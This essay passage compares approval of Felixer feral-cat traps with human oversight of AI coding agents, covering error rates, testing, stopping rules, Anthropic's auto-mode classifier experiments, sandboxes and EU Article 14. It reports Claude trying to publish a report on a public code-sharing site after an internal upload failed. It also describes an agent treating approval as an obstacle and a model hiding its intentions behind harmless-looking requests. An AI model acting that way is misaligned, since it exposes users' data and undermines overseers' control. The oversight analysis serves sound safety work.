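Two Felixers with the same software will usually make the same mistake when the same kind of animal walks past in the same way. The AI versions also share training data. The Invasive Species Council (2023) reported that the upgraded Felixers on Three Hummock Island, off Tasmania, used a program trained on photographs taken by Felixers around Australia. An installation fault, such as the rock in front of the low beam, affects only one device, though that device may repeat the resulting mistake many times.

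An average error rate doesn't show whether devices fail independently or all together. Suppose that 100 devices each meet one malleefowl a year. If each has an independent 5% chance of firing at the bird, there will be about five wrong firings a year, and more than ten in only about one year in 90. Now suppose instead that each year's software has a 5% chance of mistaking every malleefowl for a cat. In most years there will be no wrong firings, but in a bad year the devices will fire at all 100 birds. The average is five a year in both cases, but in the second case a year without wrong firings doesn't make the next update any safer.

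Updates can make a classifier worse. The Tasmanian official said the Felixer's AI improves with every detection, but Jeon and colleagues found that the simplest update, retraining a classifier on all the earlier pictures from a site, often reduced its accuracy. In a comparison of 20 camera traps, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Some species had appeared in few of the earlier pictures, and the background and the mix of animals had changed by the next period. A more careful method raised the average to 82.2%. Thylation may well use a careful method, but an approver would need test results to know.

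### Testing before arming, and for how long

Recording-only tests at each site are already common practice, but the paddock trial shows one way they can be skipped. Its permit called for two weeks without poison, a condition that an earlier trial on the same reserve had already met. However, the earlier trial had used the second version of the device, and the paddock trial used the third. Read and colleagues had warned that if the software changed, later results would not be directly comparable with theirs.

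Some managers test for much longer than the rules require. According to Reardon-Smith, they generally keep an AI Felixer in camera-only mode for several months, until it stops misidentifying other animals, and only then arm it. This is more careful than a two-week test, but waiting for a clean period gives an inaccurate device more chances to pass by luck. At a site with 280 non-target visits a fortnight, a device that wrongly targets 1% of non-targets, twice the Australian limit, has a 6% chance of getting through any one fortnight without a mistake and a 31% chance of doing so at least once in six fortnights. A manager who armed the device after its first clean fortnight could therefore be arming one that exceeds the limit.

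The manager should therefore fix the length of the final test in advance and count every mistake in it. If someone has retrained the classifier on pictures from the site, the final test should use only pictures taken later. Otherwise the test would have the problem that Beery and colleagues described, in which a classifier does well because it has already seen the background.

### Auditing the pictures

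The trial teams checked their devices' photographs, but no Australian rule appears to require an independent person to do so once a device is in use. Such checks would be manageable, since the Felixers in the Strzelecki Desert fired 304 times in 30 months and the researchers could identify what triggered each firing. An auditor could review every firing and a random sample of the other photographs to find cats that the device had let pass.

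The Strzelecki team could not identify the animal in 640 of its 17,425 pictures, and another 35 were overexposed. No device fired in any of these cases, but some of the pictures may have shown missed cats or rare animals that should have counted towards the error rate.

A separate camera can record animals that the device's own camera misses, though it misses animals too. In the paddock trial, researchers pointed a second camera at each Felixer. These cameras recorded 19 of the 44 cat detections on the Felixers' own cameras. They also recorded ten that the Felixers had missed, apparently of cats that came close but avoided walking in front of the device. An auditor who relied on the Felixer's log would not know about those ten detections.

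### Deaths out of view

A Felixer's log shows that the device fired, but not whether the animal later died elsewhere. Pedler and colleagues found six collared cats dead 230 to 700 metres from the device. They could locate the cats because each collar emailed its position once the cat had been still for more than 12 hours. Without collars, searching 700 metres in every direction would mean covering about 154 hectares around each device. Three of the six cats had no visible gel on their fur, and only laboratory tests confirmed the poison.

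A cat can also survive a firing. The team knew of 24 such cases in one part of the trial. In 18 of them, staff had not loaded enough cartridges, so the device made a loud noise but released no gel. At least one cat seems to have avoided Felixers afterwards.

Other deaths would not appear in the log. Scavengers could reach all the cat carcasses, and an animal that ate one might never have passed a Felixer. Read and colleagues considered this risk low, partly because Australian scavengers tolerate the poison better than introduced mammals do, but Pedler and colleagues called for tests of how much poison remains in the carcasses. The poison can also harm an animal without killing it directly. Rickards and colleagues note that a devil that received a smaller dose might have seizures or lose coordination, which could make a road accident or a dog attack more likely.

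Carcass searches would help only if the agency knew what share of carcasses its searchers find. If they find one in five, a search that finds nothing is still compatible with up to 15 deaths, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. The agency could measure this share by putting out marked carcasses and counting how many the searchers found. Collaring some native animals near the devices would give better evidence for species large enough to wear collars. The Strzelecki team collared cats to learn whether the device killed its targets, so its searches provide little evidence about deaths among other species.

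### When to stop

None of the Felixer trials describes a fixed number of wrong firings at which the devices had to stop. An agency could choose one by deciding how often it is willing to stop a good device by mistake. Suppose a site has 600 non-target visits a month and the authorization allows an error rate of 0.5%, or an average of three wrong firings a month. Stopping at the first wrong firing would halt a device exactly at that limit in 95% of months. Stopping at the seventh would halt it in only about 3% of months, but would halt a device with a true error rate of 2% in 95% of months.

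That rule accepts several wrong firings before anyone acts, which may be tolerable for red kangaroos and Felixer gel. For a species the programme exists to protect, the device should stop at the first wrong firing, even though this will sometimes stop a device with a very low error rate. Because mistakes repeat, every device running the same software in that species' range should stop too. If each of 100 devices stopped only after its own first mistake, 100 animals could die before the last one stopped.

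A stopping rule also depends on staff learning of mistakes in time. If they collect the pictures once a month, only the number of cartridges limits how many times the device can fire between visits. The agency would need either a data link that reports each firing with a picture or more frequent visits during the first weeks after arming.

### After an update

No regulator appears to require re-approval after software updates, but the Felixer's record shows why they should. The device treated 82% of cats as targets in the first trial and 77% in the paddock, but only 20% to 44% in the Strzelecki Desert. Pedler and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to software changes that made the device more cautious. The added caution was safer for native animals, but an agency that had planned its programme around the 77% figure would have killed far fewer cats than it expected.

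A maker that retests new software on stored pictures could also replay the older rangefinder rules, because the Felixer logs to the millisecond when each beam was broken. But Thylation trains its AI on the same kind of pictures, collected from devices across the country, and a classifier may do well on pictures it has already learned from. Fergus found that 4.8% of the images intended for testing were also in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one. A regulator testing with stored pictures would have to withhold some from the maker, including pictures from sites the maker had never used for training.

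## What the comparison shows about oversight of other AI decisions

The choice between approving each action and approving a system in advance arises wherever software can act without waiting for a person. A general demand for human control does not settle which kind of approval to require. On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to agree on. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

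The announcement does not specify which decisions a person must make, so a trap network could satisfy the first guardrail whether a person approves each kill or approves the device. A reviewer can prevent a kill by refusing the proposal, while a manager who finds wrong firings in the log can switch the devices off afterwards. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and may not have meant the principle to decide cases like this.

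### Coding agents that ask before acting

The best data on approving each action comes from AI agents, models with tools that let them run commands, edit files or send messages. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user to approve every file change and command, as the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. This is the same rule as per-kill confirmation, applied to a much wider range of actions.

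Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users are clicking by reflex. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too. In the hypothetical trap network, even a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of proposals.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous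 commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other figures in the table are derived from these.

| Planted commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
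| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier would have caught alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general. Commands that the classifier misses may also look harmless to people, just as a trap and its reviewer may both misidentify a black possum.

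Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. The company also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

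### What replaces the requests

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

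Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be right, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more input. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption therefore does not necessarily mean that someone caught a dangerous action.

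Other users write rules that let commands run without a request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had done so. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. These rules are policy-level authorization with hardly any limits. Constant requests can thus lead people to approve more in advance than they would have if asked once, carefully.

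In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command that began with "python".

According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex works inside a sandbox that determines where it can write and whether it can reach the network. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, taking three hours to review at 15 seconds each. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues do not give a refusal rate for human users that could be compared with Anthropic's 3%.

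Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Its design has several parts that a trap authorization needs. Its classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and it ignores users' very broad rules. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

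Users seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time. Approving a plan is closer to policy-level authorization than to per-kill confirmation, because one approval covers many later actions. However, a user may reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, not because it is dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

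### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. It concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not address harm to animals such as stoats.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

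The law does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A system that acts on its own might comply if the risk were low enough and someone monitored it and could stop it. The law also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since training about the bias only partly helped the students in Skitka's study.

The article sets much stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These areas include some of the uses in which a wrong match could do the most harm.

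Suppose each of the two people would refuse 40% of wrong matches. If both have to confirm a match and their errors are independent, together they would stop 64% of wrong matches. They would also refuse more correct matches than one person would, about 4% if each refused 2%.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that the draft law gave no reason why biometric identification needed two people. He suggests that the rule could guard against a single overseer with bad incentives. He also found that the draft required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The European Parliament had proposed telling overseers not to intervene where this would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, but the final article contains no such instruction.

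These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Whether oversight can excuse a bad system

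Lawmakers often assume that adding a person makes an automated system safer and more legitimate. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, examines what the person's involvement achieves and under what conditions it works.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm makes a particular decision, which is what per-kill confirmation requires. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override risk scores, but they tend to do so to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

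Green also argues that a rule that does not work can be worse than no rule, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score is not allowed to change decisions, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to change them, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about its accuracy.

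The person at the end of the process can also get the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the chief of police blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to use the system. Similarly, an agency could buy traps with a loose threshold and then blame the volunteer who approved the killing of a kea.

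Green's proposal is a demanding form of policy-level authorization, and it would not let governments run algorithms unsupervised. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and show by experiment that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

Green also sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. Deciding whether an animal is a stoat takes little discretion, so he would let the algorithm in a well-tested trap on a remote reserve do most of the deciding. He warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. On a farm where any cat may be a pet, the decision needs more discretion, so by default a person should make it, with the algorithm's help only if tests show that this improves the result.

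Laux agrees that the solution is institutional design, but doubts that agencies can always prove that oversight works. Most people accept avoiding deaths as a benchmark, but they agree less about what counts as a fair decision, so a written justification may create an illusion of certainty. Traps raise the same problem, because a trial can measure how many wallabies a device fires on but not how bad each death is.

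Laux also argues that setting a threshold is a human judgment. When a bank decides how suspicious a card payment must be before its software rejects it, that decision affects every later payment. He contrasts this with audits and appeals, which can only correct a decision after the system has made it. The choice of threshold matters more for a trap than for a bank, because a bank can reverse a mistaken rejection and a kill is permanent.

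Green's evidence also fits some tasks better than others. Much of it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which an overseer cannot check when the decision is made. A reviewer looking at a picture of an animal can sometimes see a collar or a beak, so Green's first argument is weaker when the picture is clear than when it is blurred. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he treats how far better design can improve oversight as an open question.

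Laux's second argument also applies to advance approval. If an official signs an authorization on the maker's assurance, the signature makes the device look safe without making it safer. Laux proposes rotating auditors so that they don't become dependent on the companies that hire them, though he admits new auditors may know less. Rotation could help with the Felixer, because applicants run their own site trials.

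### Limits on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the closest comparison in one respect, because the decision is also whether to kill. Green notes that "meaningful human control" of these weapons has wide support as a principle, but that there is no consensus on what it involves. The US military and the Red Cross have each proposed more concrete rules, which rely heavily on limits that people set in advance.

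The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input, so some decisions can still go to a person after the weapon has been approved.

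The directive also requires new tests after changes to a weapon's software, but no pesticide regulator appears to require this for the Felixer. The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. Nobody may have time to approve each shot during such an attack, or when a cat walks past a Felixer.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

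The limits the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons look much like the target species, expiry date and excluded areas in a trap authorization, but the ICRC wants them tight enough for a person to exercise judgment about a specific attack. A Felixer that runs for months in a forest, firing at whichever cats pass, would not meet that standard. Policy-level authorization for traps is therefore looser than what the ICRC would accept for weapons, which may be reasonable if killing a cat by mistake is less serious than killing a person.

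No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026. A group of government experts had been working on a possible agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and was due to report to the convention's review conference that November. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Its 2025 drafts referred to human judgment and control appropriate to the context. Like Burnham's principle, that wording could cover both a person who approves each attack and a person who sets limits on attacks beforehand.

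### Where the analogy fails

Coding agents differ from traps in ways that affect both kinds of approval.

| | Kill trap | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Fire or hold | Anything its tools and permissions allow |
| Place | One site | Any file or network it can reach |
| Aims | None | Completing a task, by another route if necessary |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible once the animal is dead | Often possible |
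| Cost of waiting for an answer | The animal may leave | The work stops, but can resume later |

An approver can list the species that pass a trap and count how often it fires on each. Nobody can list every command an AI agent might run, because it may write a new one. If a trap does not fire on 6,000 passing wallabies, its error rate for wallabies is probably low. But 6,000 harmless commands from an agent are little evidence about a kind of command that was not among them, just as the mainland Felixer trials could not reveal the problem with Tasmanian devils. Limiting what an agent can affect is more practical than listing what it may do. A sandbox does this without anyone having to predict each action, much as a fence keeps pets away from a trap.

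Unlike a trap, an agent may also look for a way around an obstacle. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat the need for approval as an obstacle, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless. A classifier's mistakes about wallabies don't depend on who reviews them, but an approver cannot assume the same of an agent's requests. A reviewer who catches ordinary mistakes might therefore still miss a deliberately misleading request.

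AI agents are easier to oversee when most of their actions can be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If the same share applied elsewhere, asking a person to approve only irreversible actions would mean 80 requests per 10,000 actions, or 20 minutes of reviewing. This rule refers decisions to a person based on the harm a mistake could do rather than the classifier's confidence. A trap cannot use it in the same way because every kill is irreversible, but an operator could require approval only where rare species live.

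The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Claude classified the actions itself, and it did so one at a time, so a series of steps that each seemed reversible could still add up to something permanent. Reducing the number of requests alone would not make people good at reviewing them, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

### Which lessons carry over

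The need to test human reviewers applies most clearly to other AI decisions. Anthropic's experiment was essentially the test proposed for trap reviewers, with commands instead of pictures of animals, and it provided information about reviewers that the 97% approval rate could not. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test, but Green's proposal would.

A person is also most useful when they have information that the software lacks, such as that a cat has a collar or that the user still needs the files a coding agent is about to delete. Asking the user whether they need the files is more likely to help than asking whether a command is technically dangerous, which the classifier judged far better than the testers did. In the February study, Anthropic argues against laws that require a person to approve every action, because such laws would create friction without necessarily making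 anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, but the evidence from traps supports it where requests are frequent and a classifier checks them better than a person does.

Advance approval needs limits for AI agents as much as for traps. A rule that lets an agent run any Python command has no expiry date and no shutdown condition, and usually nobody has tested what it lets through. Approval also has to keep up with software changes. These come even faster for Claude Code, which Anthropic describes as improving daily, than for the Felixer. Nobody could repeat a two-week trial that often, so approval would have to rely mostly on automated tests using cases withheld from the developer.

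The lesson about responsibility also applies to coding agents, though different people are involved. A conservation agency sets a trap's threshold and can answer for the trap's error rate. With a coding agent, the developer trains the classifier and chooses the default, an employer may set the permissions, and the user clicks "approve". The tracing condition requires at least one of them to understand what the agent can do and accept responsibility for it. A user who has just seen a hundred requests is poorly placed to do this, even if theirs is the only name in the log.
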